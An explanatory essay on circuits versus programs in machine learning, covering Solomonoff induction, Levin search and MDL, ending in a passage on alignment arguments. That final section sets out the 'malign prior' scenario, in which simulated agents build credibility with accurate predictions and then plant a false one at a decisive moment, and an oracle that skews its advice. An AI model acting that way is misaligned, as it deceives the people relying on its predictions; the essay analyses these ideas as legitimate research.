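# Neural Networks, Circuits and Programs: Whether Learned Models Can Be Made to Resemble Code

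## What does it mean to say that networks search circuits and not programs?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Neural networks now recognise images, translate languages and write text, but in most cases nobody can explain in detail how a particular network arrives at its answers. A computer program also turns inputs into outputs, but it is written as text. A programmer can read it, correct a single line and reuse part of it elsewhere.

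Another reason to prefer programs comes from learning theory of the 1960s. Under certain assumptions, the learner that predicts best is the one that looks for short programs consistent with its data. Training a network instead searches for good weights for a fixed arrangement of simple operations, which resembles an electronic circuit more than a piece of software. Some researchers conclude that training searches the wrong set of models. Others agree that it searches circuits but think this explains why networks work at all.

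### One function, three descriptions

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A short loop computes it:

```
p = 0
for b in bits: p = p ^ b
return p
```

The sign `^` stands for XOR, which yields 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. These three lines are a program in the sense used here, meaning a finite text of instructions, with loops and memory, that handles inputs of any length. They work for 20 bits and for 20 million. Computer scientists call such a method uniform because one description covers all input lengths.

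Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, define a Boolean circuit as a graph without cycles in which every node is either an input or a gate, and each gate applies AND, OR or NOT to the values of one or two other nodes. The input passes through once, and the last node holds the answer. A circuit's size is the number of its gates (some authors count the inputs as well), and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Computing the parity of 20 bits takes 19 XOR gates, if those are available. The circuit has depth 19 if the gates are chained one after another, and depth 5 if they form a tree that combines values in pairs. With only AND, OR and NOT, each XOR takes four gates, so the total rises to 76. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so computing the parity of 21 bits requires a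 different circuit.

The third description is a table that lists the answer for every possible input. For 20 bits, the table has 2^20 (1,048,576) rows, and each additional bit doubles that number.

The program is shorter to write down than the circuit only when the inputs are long enough, because the circuit's description grows with the input and the program's does not. As plain text, the loop has 39 characters, or 312 bits. For 20-bit inputs, describing the circuit's wiring means stating which two of 39 nodes feed each of 19 gates. At 6 bits per node, this takes 228 bits, so the circuit is slightly shorter than the program. For 1,000-bit inputs, the wiring takes about 22,000 bits and the loop still takes 312.

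A learner sees only examples of the function, and it chooses from a set of functions or mechanisms called its hypothesis class. Suppose the class contains every possible table for 20 bits, and the learner has seen the parities of 1,000 different inputs. The other 1,047,576 rows remain open, and every way of filling them fits the examples equally well. The learner must therefore choose using something other than the data, which is called its prior, or inductive bias. A learner that prefers short programs would very probably choose the loop, since hardly any program that short could match 1,000 answers by accident. A learner with no preference has no basis for guessing the open rows.

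### How a network computes

Each layer of a feedforward network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to every number in the result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero (Zaremba, 2016, *Learning Algorithms from Data*). Without the non-linear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, which cannot compute even the XOR of two bits.

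One can build a feedforward network for 20-bit parity by hand. Each of twenty units adds up the input bits, subtracts its own constant (0 for the first unit, 1 for the next, and so on up to 19) and replaces a negative result with zero. The output adds the twenty results with weights 1, −2, +2, −2 and so on. As the number of ones in the input grows, the output alternates between 0 and 1, giving the correct parity for all of the roughly one million inputs. For 21 bits the network needs another unit and more weights, so it is a circuit in the sense above, fixed in advance and with a single pass for each input.

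A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time. It applies the same weights at each step and carries a list of numbers, its state, from one step to the next. If the state holds the running parity, the network can do what the three-line loop does for inputs of any length.

The transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all the items of a sequence in parallel. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and then a small feedforward network, the same one at every position, processes the result. The same weights therefore work on sequences of different lengths, as a program's instructions do, but the number of layers is fixed, as in a circuit. A language model also generates its output one piece at a time, adding each piece to its input before producing the next, so the network runs inside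 a loop.

Engineers train all three designs by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation calculates this direction for all the weights at once. The method depends on small changes to the weights having small effects on the output, but a small edit to a program can have a large effect. If one changes `p = 0` to `p = 1` in the loop, all 1,048,576 answers for 20-bit inputs become wrong. If one replaces XOR with OR, only about half of them stay right. One can't tell from either result which edit to try next.

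### The objection in four premises

The objection runs as follows.

1. Of all the programs that fit the data, the shortest generalises best, meaning that it does best on cases it has not seen.
2. Training a network is a search through circuits.
3. The circuits open to that search leave out the short program, or make it expensive to express, or make it hard to find.
4. So the best network falls short of the best program.

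Zaremba's thesis states the claim about short programs most plainly. He takes it from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on a predictor that favours shorter programs, and defines an algorithm as any function that a short program can express. School addition qualifies because it needs only the sums of single digits, a rule for the carry and a rule for where to look next. A database of users and passwords does not qualify, since no short text can reproduce it, and neither does a Polish–English dictionary. Zaremba still wants a translation model to contain short programs. The rule that turns "teach" into "teaching" is an algorithm, and a model that has it need not store the two words separately. Much of what people use networks for resembles translation in requiring many facts that no short program can reproduce, and there the argument can apply only to the part that follows rules.

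The claim that networks leave out the short program goes back at least to May 2017, when François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, published *The limitations of deep learning* on the Keras blog. He argued that for most tasks, either no network of practical size exists or training cannot find it. His reason was that a network is a chain of smooth transformations that map points from one space to another, and step-by-step manipulation of symbols is not smooth. A later version of the text, the chapter *Future of AI* in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, adds the example of digit addition. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes. Chollet attributes these to the transformer interpolating between sums it has seen and never learning the rule for carrying.

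Chollet was too confident about particular tasks. In 2017, his main example of something networks couldn't learn, whatever the amount of data, was reading a product manager's description of a piece of software and writing the code. Language models now do this routinely. His argument from smoothness is also probably weaker than it looks. The hand-built parity network is a continuous function and makes no mistakes on 20 bits, so continuity alone doesn't rule out exact discrete logic for inputs of a fixed length. His remaining objections concern network size, input length and whether training finds such solutions.

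On size there is a theorem. Pinon and his co-authors compare learners that differ only in the language in which they write their hypotheses. Each learner picks the shortest description that agrees with all the examples, which is what the minimum description length principle amounts to when the data contain no noise. For such a learner they prove that the following number of examples suffices:

m = (a₁/ε) · [log(1/δ) + |f| + a₂]

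Here ε is the tolerated error rate, δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it, a₁ and a₂ are constants, and |f| is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true function f. Only |f| depends on the language. Using the rough figures above for the parity of 1,000 bits, |f| is about 22,000 for the circuit learner and 312 for the program learner, a factor of seventy. The formula gives a guarantee, not a measurement, so either learner might manage with less.

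The general results in Pinon and colleagues concern the largest ratio between the examples that the two learners need:

- If the programs may run for as long as they like, the ratio grows at least as fast as 2^n/n, where n is the number of input bits. The functions behind this result are extremely hard to compute, as its authors point out.
- If the programs must finish in polynomial time (a number of steps of order n^c for some constant c), the ratio still grows almost in proportion to n.
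- With the guarantee above as the only tool, nobody can prove a ratio much larger than the running time itself, because a circuit can imitate a program's run step by step.

It is not known whether the gain for fast programs can grow faster than linearly in n. According to the conclusion of *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, proving by this route that it can would also prove that some efficiently solvable problem needs circuits of more than linear size, which is a long-standing open problem in complexity theory. The guarantee never favours circuits by more than a constant factor.

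The word "expensive" in the objection therefore has a precise and correct meaning, but the theorems that support it have two limitations. They ignore the work of finding the shortest description, which is the whole practical difficulty. They also cover only networks that never use a weight twice, which excludes recurrent networks and transformers. Reusing weights is what allows a recurrent network to compute parity at any length, so the gap the theorems establish for plain feedforward networks may be much smaller for the designs in use.

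### Sutskever's argument for circuits

The same two opening premises can also be used to defend networks. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, began his MIT lecture *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* (given on 1 February 2018, according to a written version, *Meta Learning and Self Play*) by asking why deep learning works. His answer starts with the shortest program that generates the data. Whoever finds it has extracted all the regularity in the data and can make the best possible predictions. But nobody can find it, because the space of programs is too rough to search: a small change inside a loop alters everything the program does.

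Sutskever substitutes small circuits for programs. He describes backpropagation as solving the problem of "circuit search", in which the examples act as constraints and the weights change in small steps until the circuit satisfies them. He argues that circuits are worth finding because a network with 50 layers is a parallel computer with 50 time steps, and a good deal of reasoning fits into 50 steps when each one is so powerful. His example is a network with two hidden layers, which can learn to sort n numbers of n bits each. The textbook figure for parallel sorting is about log n steps, but the network needs fewer because a unit that adds up many inputs does more work than a comparison of two numbers. A useful class of models has to contain good solutions and make it possible to search for them, and he thinks deep networks do both.

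Sutskever asserts that training finds the best small circuit. His evidence is that training works on practical data, though he concedes that one can design data sets on which it fails. Later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Deep Learning* (2020), he preferred to speak of a large circuit whose weights contain little information, because networks with far more weights than they seem to need had turned out to generalise well. The measure of simplicity is then the information in the weights rather than the number of gates or weights, and it is much less obvious how to measure that information.

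In a later talk, Sutskever drew a less sharp distinction between circuits and programs. *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a transcript with commentary, records him describing networks as little computers and gradient descent as a search over programs for a machine with a given amount of memory and number of steps. On this view, circuits and programs differ in the memory and steps available, so a network of a hundred layers can carry out whatever fits into a hundred parallel steps.

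Sutskever and the objectors therefore agree more than they first appear to. The objection compares the best network with the best program, whereas Sutskever compares a network we can find with a program we can't. If his is the right comparison, the fourth premise can be true and still make no practical difference. The objection has practical force only if there is a workable way to search over programs, or if networks can gain some of the powers of programs and remain trainable. Chollet proposed something like the second in *The future of deep learning*, on the Keras Blog, where he imagined networks that could use loops, branches and variables.

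### Four things "program-like" can mean

People who want models to be more like programs may be asking for any of four properties. A model can be uniform. It can be compact because it defines a part once and reuses it many times. It can compute with discrete named variables, which are labeled intermediate values that are definitely one thing or another. And it can be readable, so that a person can follow its steps and predict its result. These properties are easy to treat as one because the parity loop has all four, but other ways of computing parity have only some of them.

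| Model | Uniform | Compact through reuse | Discrete named variables | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three-line loop | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same loop as machine code | yes | yes | discrete, names lost | only for specialists |
| A recurrent network that has learned parity | yes | yes | no, a list of decimals | no |
| The loop plus a stored table of all 20-bit answers | yes | no | yes | in part |
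| A 20-bit circuit made of copies of one XOR block | no | yes | discrete, wires unnamed | with patience |
| The 20-bit table with labelled columns | no | no | yes | one row at a time |
| The formula x + y − 2xy, for two bits | no | no | no, it accepts any numbers | yes |

Recurrent networks have the two properties that matter most for correct answers on long inputs, but those properties don't make them readable. A person who inspected one would find only a matrix of decimals.

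The objection rests on compactness, which is desirable under the first premise, and on uniformity, which a fixed circuit lacks. It doesn't depend on named variables or readability. A learner that found the shortest program for its data would fully meet the objection, even if that program were a dense block of machine code.

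## What would finding the best program mean?

According to Zaremba, Solomonoff proved the objection's first premise, that choosing the shortest program that fits the data "guarantees the best possible generalization". But Solomonoff's theorem is about taking a weighted vote of all programs, not choosing one. With limited data, the shortest program that fits can be wrong, as an example with prime numbers below shows.

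### Program length as a measure of simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, gives the definition as

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p, and U is a fixed universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

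The Python program `print("01"*500)` produces a string of 1,000 bits that repeats 01 five hundred times. The program is 15 characters long, or 120 bits, and three more characters are enough for a string a thousand times as long. For 1,000 coin flips, usually no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. This is because there are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits but 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that short.

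These figures depend on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much they vary. If an interpreter for language B takes c bits to write in language A, putting that interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program. So K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c, with the same c for every string.

For any two fixed languages, the constant matters less as a string grows, because the two complexities per bit converge. For a fixed string, however, the choice of languages can make the difference arbitrarily large. Anyone can design a language in which a one-character command prints one particular random string of 1,000 bits, and in that language the string has a complexity of 8 bits. Sterkenburg (2026) therefore warns in *Solomonoff Induction* that "up to a constant" is not an innocuous phrase.

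### Solomonoff's vote

Solomonoff's predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time and gives a probability for each bit before it arrives. Every program of length ℓ starts with the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of typing it by flipping a coin for each bit. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out. The total weight of the programs whose output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

and the probability that the next bit is b equals M(xb)/M(x). The weights add up to at most 1 because no program in the list is the beginning of another.

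Suppose three programs remain, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. If the 10-bit program outputs 0 next and the other two output 1, the probability of a 0 is 32/41, or about 78 per cent.

Voting guarantees a much lower limit on errors than following the shortest surviving program. Suppose that every program makes definite predictions and that one program, of 40 bits, is always right. A learner that follows the weighted majority makes at most 40 errors, because each error removes at least half of the remaining weight and the right program always keeps its weight of 2^(−40). If the learner instead follows the shortest surviving program, each error is guaranteed to remove only one program, and depending on the programming language, up to a trillion wrong programs may come before the right one.

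The general theorem also covers programs that output probabilities. It measures errors by log-loss: a predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurred loses −log₂ q bits. Certainty in the right answer costs nothing, and a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit. Over a whole sequence x, the losses of a predictor p add up to −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the product of the probabilities it gave. The proof takes two lines:

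M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(p)) · p(x), because p is one of the terms in the sum

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x) + K(p)

The vote's total loss therefore exceeds that of any computable predictor p by at most about K(p) bits. Sterkenburg proves this bound, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states it for any Turing machine but notes that individual machines can still beat the vote on individual sequences. If a predictor's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, it can beat the vote by at most about 1,000 bits in total, which over a billion predictions averages a millionth of a bit each. The same bound is useless for a data set of 500 bits, because giving each bit even odds loses only 500 bits.

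### What the proof assumes

An older and more common proof assumes that a true source generates the data. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that if the source is computable, its complexity bounds the total squared difference between his predictions and the true probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies his method for long sequences of low complexity. The convergence results in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also assume a computable source.

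This proof is a circular argument for preferring short programs. It assumes that a short program generates the data and concludes that a learner who bets on short programs will do well. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, traces the circularity to the fact that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all sources that a computer can at least approximate from below. Any Bayesian mixture converges on the truth if the truth is among its hypotheses, so the proof's conclusion only restates its assumption.

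This criticism does not apply to the regret bound, which assumes nothing about the source of the sequence. The bound compares the vote with other predictors rather than with the truth, so it holds for every sequence, including those that no program generates. For the same reason, the guarantee is modest, and the vote may do badly where every computable predictor does badly.

The bound also gives less support to short programs than one might expect. The same two-line proof works for any positive weights that add up to at most 1. The bound for a predictor with weight w is then −log₂ w bits, whatever the predictor's length. Sterkenburg concludes in the 2026 chapter that the guarantee comes from including every predictor, and that it is unclear what simplicity adds. This is right about the theorem, though any weighting has to favour some predictors. At most a thousand predictors can each have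 a thousandth of the weight, so every weighting gives a few predictors small bounds and almost all of them large ones. Length is a sensible way to choose which predictors to favour, but the proof doesn't require it.

### Why no computer can carry out the vote

Computing K(x) means ruling out every shorter program. However long we run them, some will still be running, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell whether they will ever finish.

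No computable predictor can have the same guarantee, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and that Sterkenburg gives in a short form. Suppose P is a computable predictor whose total loss stays within a constant of every other computable predictor's. We can build a sequence by repeatedly running P on the bits so far and appending a bit to which P gives a probability of at most one half. P loses at least 1 bit at every step. But this procedure is a program, so a predictor that follows it predicts each bit with certainty and loses nothing. The gap between their losses grows without limit, which contradicts the supposition.

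Solomonoff's predictions can be approximated by running more and more programs for longer. The approximations converge, but nobody can tell how far off they still are. Stopping by a fixed rule gives a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Every learner anyone can build therefore fails on some sequences that another program predicts perfectly.

### Levin search

The mathematician Leonid Levin found a way to search all programs without getting stuck on those that never finish. It needs a problem whose solutions are easy to check. Hutter explains the idea with two algorithms, of which one doesn't know the faster. Running both in parallel at half speed takes at most twice as long as the faster one alone. Levin search does the same with all programs and gives each a share of 2^(−ℓ) of the time. A sequential version, with the time allotment that Piepenbrock (2020) describes,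 goes like this:

1. In phase i, take every program of at most i bits.
2. Run each of them for 2^(i − ℓ) steps, where ℓ is its length.
3. Check every output, and stop if one solves the problem.
4. Otherwise start phase i + 1, in which every program gets twice as long.

In phase 12, a 10-bit program runs for 4 steps and a 12-bit program for one. A program of ℓ bits that needs t steps finishes in phase ℓ + log₂ t, rounded up. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps, because the programs' shares of the steps add up to at most 1, and all the phases through phase i together take fewer than twice that many. The search therefore takes about 2^ℓ × t steps, apart from a small factor and the time for checking.

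For a 40-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, this comes to 1.1 × 10^15 steps, which would take 13 days on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, it comes to 1.3 × 10^33 steps, which would take 40 million billion years on that computer and 40 million years on one a billion times faster. Sutskever's remark that nobody can find the shortest program is hard to dispute if the search has to try programs blindly.

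Even so, the method is optimal in a technical sense. Levin, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, states that every problem with quickly checkable solutions has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and a small additive term. The factor 2^ℓ counts as constant because it doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Hutter considers the method inapplicable in this form because of that factor. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asks whether the exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial.

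Levin search can learn from data by testing whether programs reproduce the examples. Passing this test shows that a program fits the examples, but doesn't show that it will be right on new cases. The regret bound doesn't carry over either, because the search returns a single program rather than a vote among programs. The first program it finds has roughly the smallest value of ℓ + log₂ t, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and t is its running time, so one extra bit of length counts as much as a doubling of the running time. Hutter gives this quantity as the Levin complexity Kt, which is computable, unlike K.

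### Minimum description length

Most practical work drops the search through all programs and keeps the idea of compression. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, tells a learner to choose the model that minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with its help. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain the usual two-part code with a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs X. The sender wants to transmit the labels Y, and first sends a hypothesis h, then the labels encoded by means of h. The total length is

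L = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X; h)

Here α(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, so the first term is the length of its description. The second term is the log-loss on the data. A hypothesis that fits the data less well than another can still have the lower total if its shorter description saves more bits than correcting its extra errors takes.

Suppose the inputs are the odd numbers from 5 upwards and the labels mark which of them are prime. One candidate program is the Python expression `2**n%n==2`, which tests whether 2^n leaves the remainder 2 when divided by n. Every odd prime passes, by Fermat's little theorem, but so do a very small share of composite numbers, the smallest of which is 341 (11 × 31). The other candidate is trial division, `all(n%d for d in range(2,n))`, which tries every possible divisor and is always right. At 8 bits per character, the Fermat test takes 72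 bits and trial division takes 224. The table gives the total length in bits, including the bits needed to encode the exceptions to the Fermat test.

| Odd numbers from 5 to | Labels sent as they are | Fermat test plus exceptions | Trial division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 339 | 168 | 72 | 224 |
| 999 | 498 | 98 | 224 |
| 9,999 | 4,998 | 276 | 224 |

Up to 339, the Fermat test fits all 168 examples, and a learner that prefers short programs will choose it over trial division. It then gets 341 wrong. Up to 999 there are three exceptions (341, 561 and 645), and the Fermat test with those exceptions encoded is still shorter than trial division. Up to 9,999 there are 22 exceptions, which take about 204 bits to encode, so trial division is shorter.

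So the first premise does not hold for every finite data set. It is closer to true in the long run, because a wrong program can stay ahead only while its exceptions add fewer bits than it saves by being shorter, which is 152 bits here. The regret bound follows from the same reasoning.

In practice the statistician chooses the code α, which need not be related to Turing machines. Rissanen, as quoted by Sterkenburg, called the role of algorithmic complexity theory in MDL "inspirational, only". MDL usually measures the complexity of whole classes of models rather than single hypotheses, and computability plays no fundamental part in it. Shaw and colleagues reconnect MDL to algorithmic complexity by proving that there are universal two-part codes, whose minimum is, up to a constant, the smallest value of K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f) over all computable model functions f. No computer can find that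 minimum in general, and they concede that the constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex. It is also difficult to train a network on such a code.

### Four meanings of "best"

The example of the prime numbers also shows that "best program" can mean at least four things. Whether a good predictor would be safe to use is a separate question.

The shortest program so far is `2**n%n==2`. The fastest, for numbers below 1,000, is a stored table of the 498 answers, which needs a single lookup. Nobody can store such a table for all 20-digit numbers, and the shortest program is also impractical at that size because writing out 2^n could take up to 10^20 bits. The slightly longer `pow(2,n,n)==2` gives the same answers with about 65 squarings because it keeps only the remainder after each step.

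Now suppose that accuracy matters and that the program may use at most 1,000 multiplications or divisions on each 20-digit number. Trial division would barely have started when it reached that limit. A longer program that runs the Fermat test with base 2 and again with base 3 is more accurate than the single test, because it also identifies 341 and 645 as composite, though it still misses 561, which passes with every base. The remaining operations are enough to run a more refined test.

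If the best program is the one that is easiest to check, then trial division is better than the Fermat test, because it restates the definition of a prime. Understanding why the Fermat test usually works requires a theorem, and discovering that it sometimes fails requires a counterexample such as 341, a composite number that passes the test in base 2.

K ignores all of this except length. Ignoring running time is a serious defect if anyone is to use the program, and Kt partly corrects it. `pow(2,n,n)==2` is 32 bits longer than `2**n%n==2`, so Kt favours it once it runs more than 2^32 (about 4 billion) times faster. It is that much faster for 20-digit numbers but not for three-digit ones. Hutter mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which brings running time into the vote in a similar way. But the rate of one bit per doubling of running time comes from the way Levin search divides its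 time, and someone who will run a program a billion times may well want a different rate.

The ranking by length also changes with the language. In Mathematica, which has a built-in primality test, `PrimeQ@n` takes 8 characters and the Fermat test `Mod[2^n,n]==2` takes 13. A learner that ranked programs by length in Mathematica would prefer the correct test from the start. Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff long regarded this dependence as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but later accepted the choice of machine as a form of prior information.

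Defenders reply that the choice of universal machine matters little given enough data. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a different machine changes the error bound only by a constant, and the method succeeds in the limit even with terrible choices. Zaremba admits that the machine is arbitrary and says he is mainly interested in unlimited data. His claim is much easier to defend when restricted to that case, but it then offers little help to a learner with 168 examples.

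Sterkenburg draws the more radical conclusion that advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal method is nearly empty, because any computable learning method counts as an approximation of it under some choice of universal machine and time limit. It is more useful to ask which prior a method has and which data it suits. This objection is weaker if the language must be fixed before anyone sees the data, as the sender and receiver must do in MDL, because nobody can then rig it to favour a particular answer. Even then, the language is a prior. A network also has a prior, from its architecture and training, and a rule that is short in Python won't automatically predict new cases better than one that is easy for a network to learn.

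## Is the best-predicting program the one we would want?

Two programs can agree on every case that anyone has checked and disagree on others. The Fermat test and trial division agree on the odd numbers up to 339 but disagree about 341, a harmless error. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), worries about harmful disagreements. He argues that a learner with a poor prior needs more data than it should, and may also end up favouring systems that nobody wants.

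### How a poor prior could favour the wrong systems

Christiano observes that fitting a network relies on a prior that nobody chose. This prior leaves out much that people take for granted, such as logic and causal reasoning, and he calls it "wrong" because people would not endorse it on reflection. As a result, networks need a great deal of data and generalize in ways that people would reject.

A neural network's poor prior isn't necessarily a safety problem by itself. If networks are what works, developers will use them for both well-behaved and badly behaved systems, and the poor prior will slow both.

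The argument therefore depends on its next step, the claim that the mismatch hurts some questions more than others. Training corrects a network wherever somebody can check the answer. Suppose one system has the goal of raising the balances that a bank displays to its customers, and another has the goal of making those customers better off. The first has to predict numbers that appear in the records every day. The second has to determine whether a customer really is better off, which no record settles, so its answers depend much more on the prior. This puts the second system, the one people want, at a disadvantage when the two compete. Training itself may also favour the simpler goal.

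Christiano says it is unclear how serious this is in practice, though he sees a reasonable chance that it will matter. The step would fail if a modest number of human judgments could correct a network's answers to questions that nobody can check.

### Better reasoners inside a worse one

His other concern is that a learner with a poor prior may find programs that contain a better one. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) illustrates this with an invented language, python^10, in which every letter outside quoted text must appear ten times in a row. Trial division takes 28 characters in Python and more than 180 in python^10. But the function `eval` runs quoted text as code, and quoted text needs no repetition, so writing `eval` the long way and quoting the ordinary program takes only 72 characters. The shortest program in python^10 is therefore nearly always an ordinary Python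 program wrapped in `eval`. If python^10 had a safety check that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass it.

Christiano thinks weighting programs by length is a poor prior in the same way. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its world could still do better than treat it as the output of a random program. It could consider only worlds where something like it exists and its actions make a difference, which excludes nearly all programs. If the agent's better predictions save more bits than it takes to describe the agent, the shortest program that predicts the data will contain the agent.

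Applied to Solomonoff's vote of all programs, this leads to the claim that the universal prior is "malign", which Christiano made in a blog post in 2016. The argument, as Xu develops it, runs roughly like this:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule, takes between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language.
2. The vote ignores running time, so a simulated universe can run until intelligent agents evolve and spread.
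3. The agents discover that their physics is simple. They conclude that whatever a short program would read out of their universe carries weight with anyone who uses the vote.
4. They choose places that a short program is likely to read, such as cells near the initial pattern, and write accurate predictions there of what people in another universe will observe. The programs that read those places gain weight.
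5. When those people face a decision that matters to the agents, the agents write a false prediction.

The program contains no instruction to deceive, so the deception adds nothing to its length. The agents think of it themselves.

Xu estimates that the Game of Life, a suitable starting pattern and a rule for reading a cell would take about 16 bytes together, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with agents. Even a thousand bytes is small compared with the observations leading up to an important decision, which he thinks would contain at least a megabyte of information. But each extra bit halves a program's weight, however long the program already is, so the important comparison is between the length of the agents' program and the length of a rival program that simulates our universe and reports what our camera sees.

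The honest program has to specify which spot in our universe it reports on. The agents can use fewer bits for this, because they only address people whose decisions they want to influence. By Xu's guesses, they can ignore all but between one in a million and one in a billion universes, keeping those whose version of the vote favours them, and all but one in a thousand decisions. These two restrictions save 30 to 40 bits, but the agents need to make up 128 bits (16 bytes). The rest would have to come from ignoring lifeless places. For example, picking out one star among 10^22 takes 73 bits. These guesses are rough, so either program could turn out shorter.

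### Objections to the argument

Agents inside a program can't observe its output. Even if they guess which cell the program reads, they can't tell whether a live cell becomes a 1 or a 0. Christiano replies that they can write to many places, using many codes, and accept that most attempts will fail. Only a tiny share of the programs that simulate our universe output what one particular camera records, and he expects a much larger share to output something agents could control. He is right that the program we would want faces the same difficulty, but nobody has calculated either share.

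The blogger nostalgebraist raises what is probably a harder problem in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). No computer can carry out Solomonoff's vote, so agents inside a computer program can't simulate a world where someone uses it. Although they can influence the vote, they therefore can't study it well enough to know what to write. They can study computable substitutes by simulating worlds whose inhabitants use them, but they would have hardly any influence on a substitute designed for practical use. Its designer would give little weight to slow programs, and a program that has to simulate the evolution of life before it makes a useful prediction is extremely slow.

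A commenter on nostalgebraist's post answered that people can manipulate a selection process without simulating all of it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what the officials look for and adapt to it. Another commenter pointed out that the other nine experts can do the same. They disagree about whether a rough understanding of the vote is enough to steer it, and neither side has a formal model that would settle this.

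In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains why he now accepts part of the argument. He used to think that if the vote gives a high probability to interference by simulators, we should expect interference too, so there is no error for anyone to exploit. He now thinks the vote is in error because it leaves out the fact that every predictor runs on a machine inside some world. As far as the vote is concerned, the data might as well come from the inside of a star. A program therefore needs bits to explain why the data come from a sensor on a robot, and agents who look for decision makers to influence provide that explanation in few bits.

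Wyeth still guesses that the vote is not malign in practice. The simulating universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have spare computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a lot about influencing other universes. Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against the programs that predicted interference.

In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter proposed admitting only programs below a fixed length and running time. That vote is computable and keeps the regret bound for every predictor it admits. Another commenter replied that such a bound can't exclude agents that predict well for years and wait for the right moment. The arithmetic supports this. Each time the vote gives a probability of one in a thousand to what actually happens, it adds 10 bits to its loss. Against a predictor of 1,000 bits, it could make a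 hundred such errors and stay within the bound, while the agents might need only one.

This matters for the objection to neural networks even if the simulated universes are fanciful. The first premise rests on a guarantee about the total loss over all predictions, but someone who acts on predictions may care far more about a few of them than about the total.

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the problem doesn't depend on a vote of programs. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict honestly. Humanity asks it whether, in ten years, the president will approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to their demands. The oracle reasons that such moments are rare in reality and easy to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators probably want to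 influence oracles like itself. It therefore predicts whatever the simulators would show it, and humanity receives advice that serves the simulators.

Matolcsi attributes much of the problem to the question people ask the predictor. He argues that they should ask which choice has the higher expected value, rather than which observation is most probable, because a decision matters far more if the situation is real than if it is a brief simulation. However, an oracle that estimates expected values would need information about what people value. He doubts that any of this will matter in practice in the near future, and that is hard to dispute on present evidence.

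### Learning the prior

Christiano prefers to solve this problem by giving the learner a prior so good that no program inside the learner can improve on it. His proposal, "learning the prior", takes that prior from human judgment.

Suppose an agency has ten million records of rainfall and floods, and wants to predict floods on rivers where engineers have just built the first dams. The usual method trains a network on the old records and applies it to the new cases, in the hope that what it learned carries over. People understand what a dam does, but they can't read ten million records. Christiano proposes to condense the records into a text Z of background assumptions, which people can read:

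1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are, and a network learns to imitate their judgments. This gives Prior(Z).
2. People assume that a given text is true and predict the outcome y of a single record from its inputs x. Another network learns to imitate these predictions, which gives P(y | x, Z).
3. A computer searches for the text Z* with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z), where the sum runs over all the old records.
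4. People read Z* and make predictions for a random sample of the new cases. A network trained on their answers predicts the remaining cases.

The method assumes that once Z is fixed, the prediction for one record doesn't depend on the others, so nobody has to read more than Z and one record at a time. With the signs reversed, the formula in step 3 is the two-part code of minimum description length, except that how plausible people find the hypothesis replaces its length.

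One candidate text might say that a river floods when more water arrives than its bed can carry, and that 50 mm of rain in two days is usually enough. A second might add that floods are more likely on odd dates, which happens to fit the records slightly better.

| Text | Cost of implausibility, in bits | Loss on the records, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
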